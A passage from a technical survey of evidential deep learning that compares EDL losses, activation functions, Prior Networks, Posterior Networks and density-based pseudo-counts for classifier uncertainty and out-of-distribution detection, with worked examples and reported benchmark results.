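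Both parts of the loss use only labelled training examples, so they do not directly train a digit classifier to output low evidence for inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph of a cat.

### What the propositions guarantee

Sensoy and colleagues prove three propositions about the squared-error loss without the KL penalty. The first is that each class's variance term is smaller than its error term. From this they conclude that training prioritizes fitting the labels over reducing the variance. That conclusion does not strictly follow, because gradient descent depends on the slopes of the two terms and the proposition compares only their sizes.

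The second proposition is that adding evidence for the correct class always lowers the error term. For example, changing α from (5, 2, 1) to (6, 2, 1) lowers the term from 0.219 to 0.173.

According to the third proposition, removing evidence from the wrong class with the most evidence also lowers the error term. The proof assumes that this class still has the highest probability among the wrong classes after the removal.

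Removing evidence for a smaller wrong class can have the opposite effect. Suppose α = (2, 10, 2) and the first class is correct. Removing the one unit of evidence for the third class raises the error term from 1.27 to 1.31, because most of the freed probability goes to the second class, which is also wrong. The KL penalty also rises, from 1.92 to 2.29, because Dir(1, 10, 1) is further from flat than Dir(1, 10, 2). Gradient descent can therefore add evidence for one wrong class while removing evidence for another.

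The propositions also describe changes to the output for a single example. All examples share the network's weights, so an update that improves one output can make another worse.

### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested their method with LeNet, a small convolutional network. In one demonstration they trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then gradually rotated an image of a 1. The softmax version classified the image with high probability as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential version's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

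Sensoy and colleagues then compared EDL with an ordinary softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian neural networks. On MNIST, EDL achieved 99.3% accuracy, and the other methods ranged from 99.1% to 99.5%. A harder test used photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. EDL achieved 83%, compared with 76% for softmax, 79% for the ensemble and 84% for both dropout and the best Bayesian network. These figures count a prediction with u = 1 as an error, although it is in effect no answer. When they kept only predictions with u below a threshold, lowering the threshold raised accuracy, eventually to 100%.

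Two tests used unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifiers received images of letters from notMNIST, and the photograph classifiers received the five held-out CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. None of the classes a classifier can predict is correct for these images, so the best output gives every class equal probability, which maximises entropy. In both tests, EDL's predictions came closer to maximum entropy than those of the other methods.

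The remaining test used adversarial images made with the Fast Gradient Sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. On the altered digits, dropout was the most accurate method, but its wrong predictions were still confident. EDL was less accurate, but its wrong predictions had high entropy. On the altered photographs, EDL's wrong predictions also had higher entropy than those of the other methods. Sensoy and colleagues left out the ensemble because its training had already included adversarial images.

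These comparisons all used the entropy of the mean prediction, not the uncertainty mass u. Sensoy and colleagues chose entropy for fairness, since the other methods do not produce u. But this entropy does not depend on the Dirichlet strength. The results therefore show that EDL made less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is useful, but they do not test whether u identifies missing evidence.

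The entropy plots also cover only the unfamiliar images, so a classifier that was unsure about everything would do well on them. A direct test would measure how well entropy separates digits from letters. In a later test, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) found that EDL's uncertainty did not consistently rise as inputs moved away from the synthetic training data.

### Examples that stop contributing to training

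EDL's accuracy on MNIST does not carry over to harder data sets. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) tested a network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network reached 36% accuracy, even without the KL penalty, while the same architecture with softmax reached 76%.

They trace the problem to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence. Gradient descent updates the weights through the logits, and the chain rule gives the gradient for each logit as a product:

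∂L/∂z_k = ∂L/∂α_k × de_k/dz_k

With the log loss, the first factor for the correct class is 1/S − 1/α_y. For three classes and no evidence, this equals 1/3 − 1 = −0.67, so more evidence for the correct class would reduce the loss. The second factor is the slope of the activation function. ReLU has zero slope for negative logits, so if every logit is negative, the whole gradient is zero and the example has no effect on the weights.

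A softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy does not have this problem. The gradient of its loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, and p_k depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes and equal logits, the gradient for the correct class is −0.67, however negative the logits are.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the failure on four MNIST images. They trained LeNet with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss, without dropout or the KL penalty. Accuracy reached 50% and was still 50% after 100 iterations, because the two misclassified images had zero evidence. The softmax version classified all four correctly after a few iterations. An image with zero evidence could recover if updates from other images raised its logits above zero, but that did not happen here.

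The KL penalty makes the problem worse. It reduces evidence for wrong classes without adding any for the correct class, so it can move an example towards zero evidence but cannot bring it back. The squared error is bounded, so the penalty can also outweigh it. At α = (1, 1000, 1), the penalty is 11.1 and the squared error is 1.99.

Pandey and Yu also analyse two simpler penalties, the total evidence for the wrong classes and the total belief in them. In the running example, these equal 1 and 0.125. The belief penalty never exceeds 1, and its gradient shrinks toward zero when the wrong evidence is very large. The evidence penalty still corrects large errors, but with an exponential activation its gradient grows with the evidence and can make training unstable. Neither penalty produces a gradient for an example with no evidence.

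### Choosing the activation function

The usual alternatives to ReLU are softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), and the exponential, exp(z). The table lists the evidence each function produces, followed by the function's slope at that point.

| Logit z | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0, slope 0 | 0.007, slope 0.007 | 0.007, slope 0.007 |
| 0 | 0, slope 0 | 0.69, slope 0.50 | 1, slope 1 |
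| 5 | 5, slope 1 | 5.01, slope 0.99 | 148, slope 148 |

Softplus and the exponential never have zero slope, so training can become very slow but doesn't stop completely. For example, if three logits all equal −5, the log-loss gradient for the correct class is about −0.0045 with either activation, roughly 150 times smaller than with softmax.

Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential activation because its slope is steeper than softplus's by a factor of 1 + exp(z), where z is the logit. For negative logits this factor is less than 2, and it approaches 1 as the logits become more negative, so the exponential has almost no advantage where the gradient is weakest.

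The exponential has a much larger advantage when the network is confidently wrong. At α = (1, 1000, 1), the log-loss gradient that reduces the second class's evidence is about 0.997 with the exponential, compared with about 0.001 with ReLU or softplus. However, the exponential can make evidence grow extremely quickly at large positive logits.

### Restoring the missing gradient

Changing the activation reduces the problem but does not remove it, so Pandey and Yu add another term to the loss:

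L_cor = −u ln e_y

The weight u is the current uncertainty mass, which training treats as a constant. With exponential evidence, ln e_y is the correct class's logit z_y, so this term's gradient with respect to z_y is −u. At zero evidence the gradient is −1, as strong as the largest gradient a softmax classifier can produce for the correct class. The gradient weakens as the total evidence grows.

The added term can still be strong when there is a fair amount of evidence. In the running example, u = 0.375, so the term's gradient is −0.375, while the log loss contributes −0.3. In a later version, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) applies the term only when the correct class's logit is negative.

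Pandey and Yu tested their repair on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a larger network than LeNet. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent. The 2018 method sets λ, the final strength of the KL penalty, to 1. The softmax network achieved 75.7%, and random guessing would give 1%.

| Loss | λ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
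| Log loss | 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0 | 66.4 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 1 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 69.4 |
| Squared error | 0 | 35.8 | 20.5 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Squared error | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 66.6 |

With the loss and KL penalty strength from 2018, all three activations perform at chance level, and the repair raises accuracy to 66.6%. Without the KL penalty, the exponential activation already matches softmax under every loss, and the repair makes almost no difference. Most of the repair's benefit therefore comes from counteracting the penalty.

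The results also weaken the case for the exponential activation. At full penalty strength, softplus is far more accurate than the unrepaired exponential under both the log loss and the expected cross-entropy. Under the expected cross-entropy, it also beats the repaired exponential, by 73.1% to 69.4%. The experiment does not include softplus with the repair, so the last column cannot show which activation works best with the repair.

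Pandey and Yu also counted how many of the 50,000 training images had almost no evidence (u of at least 0.99) under the log loss at full penalty strength. With ReLU, all 50,000 did. The count was 48,318 with the exponential and 29,483 with softplus, which matches their order in accuracy. With the repair, the count fell to 30.

Weakening the penalty is a simpler remedy. With the log loss and λ = 0.01, softplus achieves 75.6% and the exponential 76.0%, about the same as softmax. But removing the penalty entirely makes u less informative. Pandey and Yu found that with λ = 0, the network gave almost all its CIFAR-100 test predictions a low u, including the wrong ones.

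Pandey and colleagues observed the same trade-off on adversarial images. Without the penalty, u stayed low even as stronger attacks reduced accuracy. A stronger penalty made u rise with the attack's strength but also reduced the network's accuracy.

The repair has only a small effect on the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Pandey and Yu tested whether u could distinguish CIFAR-100 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 74.3% with ReLU, 80.6% with softplus, 88.0% with the exponential and 88.3% with the repair. Using an ordinary network's largest softmax probability instead gave 86.7%. The repaired network's lead over softmax is therefore only 1.6 points, on a single pair of data sets.

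### How much the activation matters in practice

Pandey and colleagues also propose an activation that equals exp(z) for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones. It keeps the exponential's slope where evidence is low, but evidence grows only linearly at large logits. On CIFAR-100, it achieved 75.5% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for softplus and 75.8% for the exponential. The repair added 0.2 to 0.5 points to each.

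Results for the older activations on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, changed considerably between the two papers. Softplus achieved 85.2% accuracy and the exponential 89.9% in 2023, while both achieved about 90% in 2025. ReLU fell from 85.3% to 33.1%. The training set-up therefore seems to matter more than the choice between softplus and the exponential. The evidence against ReLU is stronger, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 experiments averaged 19.5% over three runs, compared with about 95% for every other activation.

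The repair also works against one of Sensoy and colleagues' original aims, which was to shrink the evidence to zero for training examples that the network cannot classify. Some of these are hard examples that it could eventually learn, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The repair increases evidence for the given label in all of them, because nothing in the loss distinguishes them.

Even with the repair, a strong penalty leaves the network under-confident. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 1, Pandey and colleagues report an accuracy of about 70% but an expected calibration error of 26.4%. Without the repair, the calibration error was only 1.6%, but accuracy was 34.3%. The unrepaired network gave nearly uniform predictions for many images, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy.

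## Controlling the evidence on unfamiliar inputs with outlier examples or density estimates

The 2018 EDL loss uses only labelled training examples, so it does not directly limit the evidence a network outputs for other inputs. Researchers have added such a limit in two ways. Some also train the network on outliers, which are examples that represent unfamiliar inputs, and reward it for outputting a flat Dirichlet on them. Others estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data and make the evidence proportional to that estimate.

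### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales train on outliers, and call the resulting Dirichlet networks Prior Networks. A Prior Network computes α_k = exp(z_k), so its mean is the ordinary softmax output, and the training objective has to determine the strength S. Each labelled example has a sharp target Dirichlet in the corner of its class, and each outlier has a flat one. The loss is

L = average over training examples of KL( Dir(1 + ν e_y) ‖ Dir(α) ) + average over outliers of KL( Dir(1) ‖ Dir(α) )

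Here e_y is the one-hot label (not an amount of evidence), with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and ν is a number chosen before training. With three classes and ν = 100, an example of the first class has the target Dir(101, 1, 1), with S = 103. An outlier has the target Dir(1, 1, 1), with S = 3.

This form of the sharp target comes from the 2019 follow-up paper. The 2018 version fixes the target's total strength at 100 or 1,000, gives almost all of it to the correct class, and splits the rest equally among the others. For the two photographic data sets, Malinin and Gales also added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

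The outliers differed for each data set. For MNIST, they were sampled from a factor analysis model, a simple statistical model of the digits, with its variance increased to push the samples towards the edge of the digit distribution. For SVHN, the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, and for CIFAR-10 they were CIFAR-100 photographs, which show different objects in a similar style.

The MNIST network separated digits from characters in other alphabets with an AUROC of 100%, but an ordinary softmax network already achieved 98.8%. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10. Using differential entropy, the Prior Network achieved 98.5% against SVHN and 94.6% against both LSUN (photographs of rooms and other scenes) and Tiny-ImageNet. The softmax network's entropy achieved 90.8%, 91.4% and 88.7% respectively, and Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as softmax.

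### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

The 2018 loss uses the forward KL divergence, which puts the target first. This order heavily penalizes a network for assigning low density where the target has high density, which causes problems when similar inputs have different labels.

Suppose the training set contains many near-identical inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 2. The loss then averages over two targets, Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1). Up to a constant, this average equals the divergence from an even mixture of the two targets, which has peaks in two corners. The network outputs a single Dirichlet, which cannot match that shape, so the loss is lowest when the Dirichlet is wide enough to cover both peaks. Minimising the average loss numerically gives about Dir(0.28, 0.28, 0.17).

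The strength of this Dirichlet is 0.73, well below the 3 of a flat Dirichlet. The network therefore treats a familiar but ambiguous input as less familiar than an outlier. It also gives the third class a probability of 0.23, although none of these inputs had that label.

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* puts the network's output first instead:

L = average over training examples of KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + ν e_y) ) + a similar term for outliers

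The average is now over the logarithms of the target densities. The log density of a Dirichlet is linear in its parameters, apart from a normalizing constant, so averaging the logarithms is the same as averaging the parameters. For the ambiguous inputs, (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) average to (51, 51, 1). The resulting Dirichlet has a single sharp peak halfway between the first two corners and gives the third class a probability of only 0.01.

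| Training examples | Best α, forward KL | S | Best α, reverse KL | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled 1 | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | (101, 1, 1) | 103 |
| Half 1, half 2 | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | (51, 51, 1) | 103 |
| Outliers | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Under reverse KL, the strength separates training examples from outliers, and the mean describes the mix of labels. But the value of 103 comes from the choice of ν, so a region with ten training examples has the same target strength as one with ten thousand.

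Malinin and Gales confirmed the difference between forward and reverse KL on synthetic data with three overlapping classes, using a thin shell of points around the data as outliers. The network trained with forward KL had higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data. With reverse KL, mutual information was low throughout the data and high outside it.

Reverse KL also made the networks more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the forward-KL network had an error rate of 14.7% without the additional cross-entropy term, compared with 7.5% for reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary network. The paper gives no forward-KL results for data sets with 100 or more classes, where the method is difficult to train. The reverse-KL network had an error rate of 28.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 30.4%.

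The next table gives the paper's AUROC, in per cent, for detecting unfamiliar inputs by mutual information. The CIFAR-10 networks used CIFAR-100 as outliers, and the CIFAR-100 network used Tiny-ImageNet. The ensemble of five ordinary networks used no outliers.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ensemble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
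| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

Malinin and Gales also replaced the outliers with adversarial images. The target for such an image was Dir(1 + e_y), for example Dir(2, 1, 1), which favours the correct class but is almost flat. To avoid detection, an attacker then has to change the predicted class without lowering the strength. Malinin and Gales tested this with attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, and measured success on a scale where 0.5 means the attack completely defeats the network and its detector. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the attack scored 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5 against the other defences. On CIFAR-100, the Prior Network's advantage was smaller.

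### Generated outliers

Choosing a set of outliers is difficult for images because an image can be unfamiliar in so many ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers Using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) extends EDL by generating the outliers automatically. The method combines a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short latent code and reconstructs the image from it, with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce examples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

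*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021) explains that the generator learns to perturb the latent codes of training images, and that the perturbed codes yield outliers for the classifier. Starting from real images should keep many of the outliers close to the training data, where they can mark its boundary more precisely than random noise would.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, a code notebook for the method, Sensoy describes it as implicit density modelling. A classifier that learns to separate real examples from generated ones effectively estimates the ratio between their densities, so the method is related to the density estimates discussed below. Sensoy and colleagues report that it estimates uncertainty better than recent Bayesian and anomaly detection methods on familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

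*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2021) trains an evidential network jointly with a Wasserstein GAN. The aim is to give unfamiliar inputs high vacuity, to distinguish them from inputs near a class boundary. In the paper's experiments, the method detected unfamiliar inputs better than the methods it was compared with.

Generated outliers may still not represent unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. *UQGAN* (2022) also trains a classifier with a GAN, but one that does not output a Dirichlet. After training on 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes, it distinguished them from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 65.4% for softmax entropy. It distinguished them from the other 100 Tiny-ImageNet classes with an AUROC of only 59.2%, close to the 58.7% for softmax entropy.

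### When the training outliers differ from those met in use

The main objection to training on outliers is that the network may receive different ones in use. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue in *Posterior Network* that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. They add that nothing bounds the total evidence a Prior Network assigns across all inputs. A Prior Network could therefore be very certain about an input that resembles neither its training data nor its outliers.

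They tested this with two reverse-KL Prior Networks for MNIST digits. One was trained with random noise as outliers, and the other with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The test inputs were Fashion-MNIST and K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They also tested both sets unscaled, with pixel values up to 255 instead of 1.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), in per cent, for detection by S. A score of 100% again means perfect separation, but the score for random guessing depends on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so these figures cannot be compared with AUROC figures.

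| Test inputs | Noise as outliers | Clothes as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 78.1 |
| Clothes | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Japanese characters, unscaled | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Clothes, unscaled | 9.0 | 87.5 |

The second network detected clothes perfectly but was much worse at detecting Japanese characters. Scores of about 9% indicate that a network was more certain about the unscaled images than about real digits.

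*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same research group, contains a clearer example. It trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as outliers. The network's AUC-PR for detecting unfamiliar images was 99.9% on SVHN but only 59.6% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. A deep ensemble trained without outliers scored 82.5% and 74.2%, so training on house numbers helped the network detect house numbers but left it worse than the ensemble at detecting faces.

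The 2019 Prior Network results include a similar failure. The CIFAR-100 network, trained with Tiny-ImageNet as outliers, scored 57.8% on CIFAR-10, while the ensemble scored 76.5%. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the outliers and the classifier's limited accuracy, and consider the reverse-KL loss itself sound.

But outliers don't have to match the test inputs exactly. Malinin and Gales trained their CIFAR-10 network with outliers from CIFAR-100, and it detected SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC of 98.5% without having trained on any. Outliers that closely resemble the training data can apparently help a network detect more distant inputs. This doesn't work for all distant inputs, since using clothes as outliers did not help a network detect unscaled Japanese characters.

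### Pseudo-counts from a density estimate

Charpentier and colleagues' alternative, the Posterior Network, needs no outliers. An encoder network maps each input x to a short vector z, known as its latent vector. For every class k, a density model then estimates how common latent vectors like z are among the training examples of that class. The Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + N_k p(z | k)

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k and p(z | k) is the estimated density. The 1 comes from a flat prior, and N_k p(z | k) takes the place of EDL's evidence e_k. Charpentier and colleagues call it a pseudo-count.

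Each density model is a normalizing flow, which consists of an invertible function g with learned parameters. The function transforms z into a point in a space where the density has a simple form φ, such as a standard Gaussian. The density at z is then

p(z) = φ(g(z)) × |det(∂g/∂z)|

The determinant corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around z, so the density integrates to one whatever parameters training gives g.

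This constraint limits the total evidence because N_k p(z | k) integrates to N_k over the whole latent space. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a budget of certainty. If training raises the density around the training examples, the density must fall elsewhere.

Suppose that a class has 5,000 training examples. A density of 0.02 gives 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 pseudo-counts, while a density of 0.000001 gives 0.005. With three classes of this size, the outputs for three different inputs could be:

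| Densities for the three classes | α | S | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0, 0) | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.029 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0) | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.029 |
| (0.000001, 0.000001, 0.000001) | (1.005, 1.005, 1.005) | 3.015 | 0.995 |

The first two rows match the outputs of a reverse-KL Prior Network with ν = 100. In a sparser part of the training data, where the density for the first class was 0.002, the Posterior Network would output (11, 1, 1), but the Prior Network's target would still be (101, 1, 1).

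Pseudo-counts depend on the scale of the latent space, because a density is an amount per unit of volume, so they are not literal counts of similar examples. Doubling every coordinate of a six-dimensional latent space would divide all densities by 2⁶ = 64, and the 100 pseudo-counts would become 1.6 although the data had not changed. Charpentier and colleagues added a batch normalization layer after the encoder because it made training more stable. The layer also standardizes the scale of each coordinate, which prevents that scale from being arbitrary.

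### The uncertain cross-entropy loss

The Posterior Network trains its encoder and flows together. The loss for an example with correct class y is

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) − λ H(Dir(α))

The first two terms are the uncertain cross-entropy, another name for the expected cross-entropy that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir considered for EDL. H is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, and λ is a small weight. For labelled examples, this loss equals the reverse-KL loss with ν = 1/λ, apart from a constant and an overall scale.

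Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, so the entropy term has very little influence on a single example. When the first class is correct, moving from Dir(1, 1, 1) to Dir(101, 1, 1) lowers the uncertain cross-entropy from 1.5 to 0.02. The entropy also falls, from −0.69 to −7.27, but this adds less than 0.0001 to the loss. The main restraint on evidence must therefore come from the normalized density.

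An experiment by Charpentier and colleagues on Sensorless Drive, a data set of electrical measurements from motors, supports this. They held out two classes as unfamiliar inputs, which the full method detected using S with an AUC-PR of 88.7%. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced the AUC-PR to 82.6%, but removing the flows reduced it to 31.2%.

### How well the Posterior Network detects unfamiliar inputs

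On Sensorless Drive, the 88.7% compares with 50.6% for an ensemble, 40.6% for dropout and 38.1% for a reverse-KL Prior Network. In the MNIST test, the Posterior Network scored 94.6% on Japanese characters and 97.2% on clothes, and it detected both sets of unscaled images perfectly.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUC-PR was 77.7%, compared with 53.6% for dropout and 49.4% for the reverse-KL Prior Network. But this Prior Network was a weak baseline, since it had only random noise as outliers and its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 92.5% in the 2019 paper on reverse KL. The result shows that a Prior Network is hard to train without suitable outliers, but provides less evidence about how well it can perform with them.

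The Posterior Network's largest mean probability detected SVHN slightly better than S did, by 80.2% to 77.7%, and with a different encoder, ResNet, by 79.9% to 72.3%. These results give no reason to prefer S as the score. The mean should also respond to unfamiliarity, because it returns to the flat prior when all the densities are low.

The strength S was more useful for images that became gradually harder to recognise. Charpentier and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images in 15 ways, at increasing severity. The Posterior Network's average S fell more than that of the other methods, while its accuracy remained high.

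The quality of the density estimate depends on the encoder. Charpentier and colleagues estimated densities in a low-dimensional latent space, where estimation is easier than in pixel space. Earlier generative models trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs had also failed to distinguish those photographs from SVHN images. However, the encoder learns to keep whatever separates the training classes and may discard the features that make an input unfamiliar. If it maps an unfamiliar image to a dense part of the latent space, the image receives a large pseudo-count even if the density estimate is accurate.

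### One flow for all classes

A Posterior Network for 1,000 classes needs 1,000 flows. The Natural Posterior Network reduces this to one flow for the whole training set. A linear layer followed by a softmax gives the class probabilities q_k, and the flow gives the density p(z). The parameters are

α_k = 1 + B p(z) q_k

where B is a fixed total budget. In the earlier example with three classes of 5,000 examples, the densities (0.02, 0, 0) give an overall density of 0.02 / 3. Multiplying this by a budget of 15,000 gives 100 pseudo-counts, all for the first class, so the output is again (101, 1, 1). By Bayes' rule, the two formulas agree whenever B is the number of training examples and the estimates are exact. In practice, Charpentier and colleagues let B grow with the dimension of the latent space, because this helped the density to cover larger volumes.

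The loss has the same two parts as before, but the flow is also trained alone before and after the joint training. Replacing the Dirichlet with another distribution extends the method to regression.

On CIFAR-10, a single flow performed about as well as one per class. The table gives the AUC-PR for S in the 2021 experiments, in per cent. (For the ensemble of ordinary networks, the score is the variance of the predictions.)

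| Method | SVHN | CelebA | SVHN, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Posterior Network | 79.2 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| Ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks | 83.2 | 82.1 | 98.9 |

On the held-out classes of Sensorless Drive, the single flow was worse, with 79.5% compared with 92.6%. The benefit is therefore mainly lower cost.

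The ensemble in the last row adds the pseudo-counts of its members, as in cumulative fusion. But the members are not independent sources, because they all learn from the same training set. Five members that each assign 100 pseudo-counts to an input would give it 500, although together they were trained on no more examples than one member was. The sum can still rank inputs well, but it makes u too low.

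Charpentier and colleagues also prove that the evidence approaches zero far from the training data. For almost any input x, the density of the latent vector of δx tends to zero as δ tends to infinity. The theorem assumes a ReLU encoder whose weights satisfy an independence condition, and a density with bounded slope.

The high scores on unscaled images agree with this theorem, since an unscaled image is a normally scaled one multiplied by 255. But the theorem does not cover a normally scaled photograph of an unfamiliar object. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that if the task is to recognise shapes, the latent space may contain no information about colour, so the network would probably miss a change of colour.

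### Separating the density estimate from the classifier

Density-aware EDL, which Yoon and Kim proposed in 2024, uses a density estimate only at prediction time. The method first trains a classifier with an EDL objective, then fits a density model to the classifier's features for the training examples. For a new input, it combines the density of the input's features with the classifier's output, so the classifier does not have to learn how far the input is from the training data.

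Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, go further and train the classifier and the density model independently. They start from the number of training examples one would expect to find near an input x. With n training examples in total, this number is proportional to n p(x), and a share p(k | x) of them should belong to class k. Their Dirichlet parameters are therefore the prior parameters plus

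n × estimated density of x × estimated probability of class k

The classifier could be a random forest, for example, because it does not need an EDL loss or even gradient descent. If both estimates converge to the true values as the training set grows, the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities.

Carlotti and colleagues contrast this formula with the Posterior Network, which multiplies the number of examples in a class by the density within that class. They list needing only one density model as an advantage of their method. But the Natural Posterior Network, which they don't include in their experiments, already had a single density and separate class probabilities. Their method differs from it in its independent training and its use of n as the budget.

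Their density model for MNIST is a normalizing flow over the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they fit Gaussian distributions to 640 features from the trained classifier. The formula uses the density of the input itself, so replacing it with the density of these features brings the method closer to the Posterior Network's use of a latent space.

The table shows Carlotti and colleagues' AUROC results in per cent, averaged over four runs. The figures for density-aware EDL come from their implementation, so they may differ from Yoon and Kim's. In the last row, the training data are spectra of galaxies and quasars from the LAMOST telescope, and the unfamiliar inputs are spectra of stars.

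| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | EDL | Posterior Network | Density-aware EDL | Deep ensemble | Density-informed pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | K-MNIST | 91.2 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 92.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 75.2 | 77.6 | 86.1 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| LAMOST | Stars | 49.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 74.3 | 67.9 |

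Density-informed pseudo-counts outperform the other Dirichlet networks in every row of the table except Omniglot, where density-aware EDL does equally well, and they roughly match the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a single pass. Part of the advantage may come from a more accurate classifier. The method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 88.8% for density-aware EDL, 81.7% for the Posterior Network and 75.4% for EDL, and a more accurate network probably also has features that separate unfamiliar images more clearly. All these results come from the method's developers, and independent tests of density-based and outlier-trained networks have been less favourable.

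The two Charpentier papers and Carlotti and colleagues disagree on whether to train the parts together. The Posterior Network's AUC-PR on Sensorless Drive fell from 88.7% to 71.8% when its flows were trained only after the encoder. But the Posterior Network's class predictions also depend on the flows, so a poor density estimate can make it choose the wrong class. Carlotti and colleagues avoid this risk because their density estimate changes a prediction's confidence but not which class ranks first.

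They also removed each component in turn to measure its contribution. Removing the density model lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 96.9% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing, while removing the classifier left it at 96.9%. The classifier had no effect because the class probabilities sum to one, so S equals a constant plus n times the estimated density, and ranking inputs by S is the same as ranking them by density.

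The same is true of both kinds of Posterior Network, where S is a constant plus a multiple of the density in the latent space. When S is used to detect unfamiliar inputs, all three methods are density estimators. The Dirichlet doesn't change how they rank inputs, but it determines how quickly the predicted class probabilities return to the prior as the density falls.

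## Later changes to the prior, the loss and the output distribution

Density-based methods replace the source of EDL's evidence. Other revisions keep the 2018 network but change the prior added to its evidence, the loss that trains it, or its Dirichlet output distribution.

### Tuning the prior weight

The 2018 method fixes the prior weight W at the number of classes K, which gives α_k = e_k + 1. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, choose W on validation data instead, because they object to how strongly a flat prior dilutes the evidence when there are many classes. If w = W/K is the prior's share for each class, the mapping becomes

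α_k = e_k + w, u = K w / S

For the evidence (4, 1, 0), the prior weights W = 3 and W = 1 give:

| W | α | S | u | Projected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (5, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.375 | (0.625, 0.25, 0.125) |
| 1 | (4.33, 1.33, 0.33) | 6 | 0.167 | (0.722, 0.222, 0.056) |

The R-EDL paper still gives the formula u = K/S. With W = 1, u would be 0.5 and the opinion's masses would sum to 1.33. The follow-up paper on Re-EDL corrects the formula. The error doesn't affect how a single network ranks its inputs by u, since both versions are proportional to 1/S.

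Dividing the top and bottom of the projected probability by w shows what tuning W does:

(e_k + w) / (e_1 + … + e_K + K w) = (e_k / w + 1) / (e_1 / w + … + e_K / w + K)

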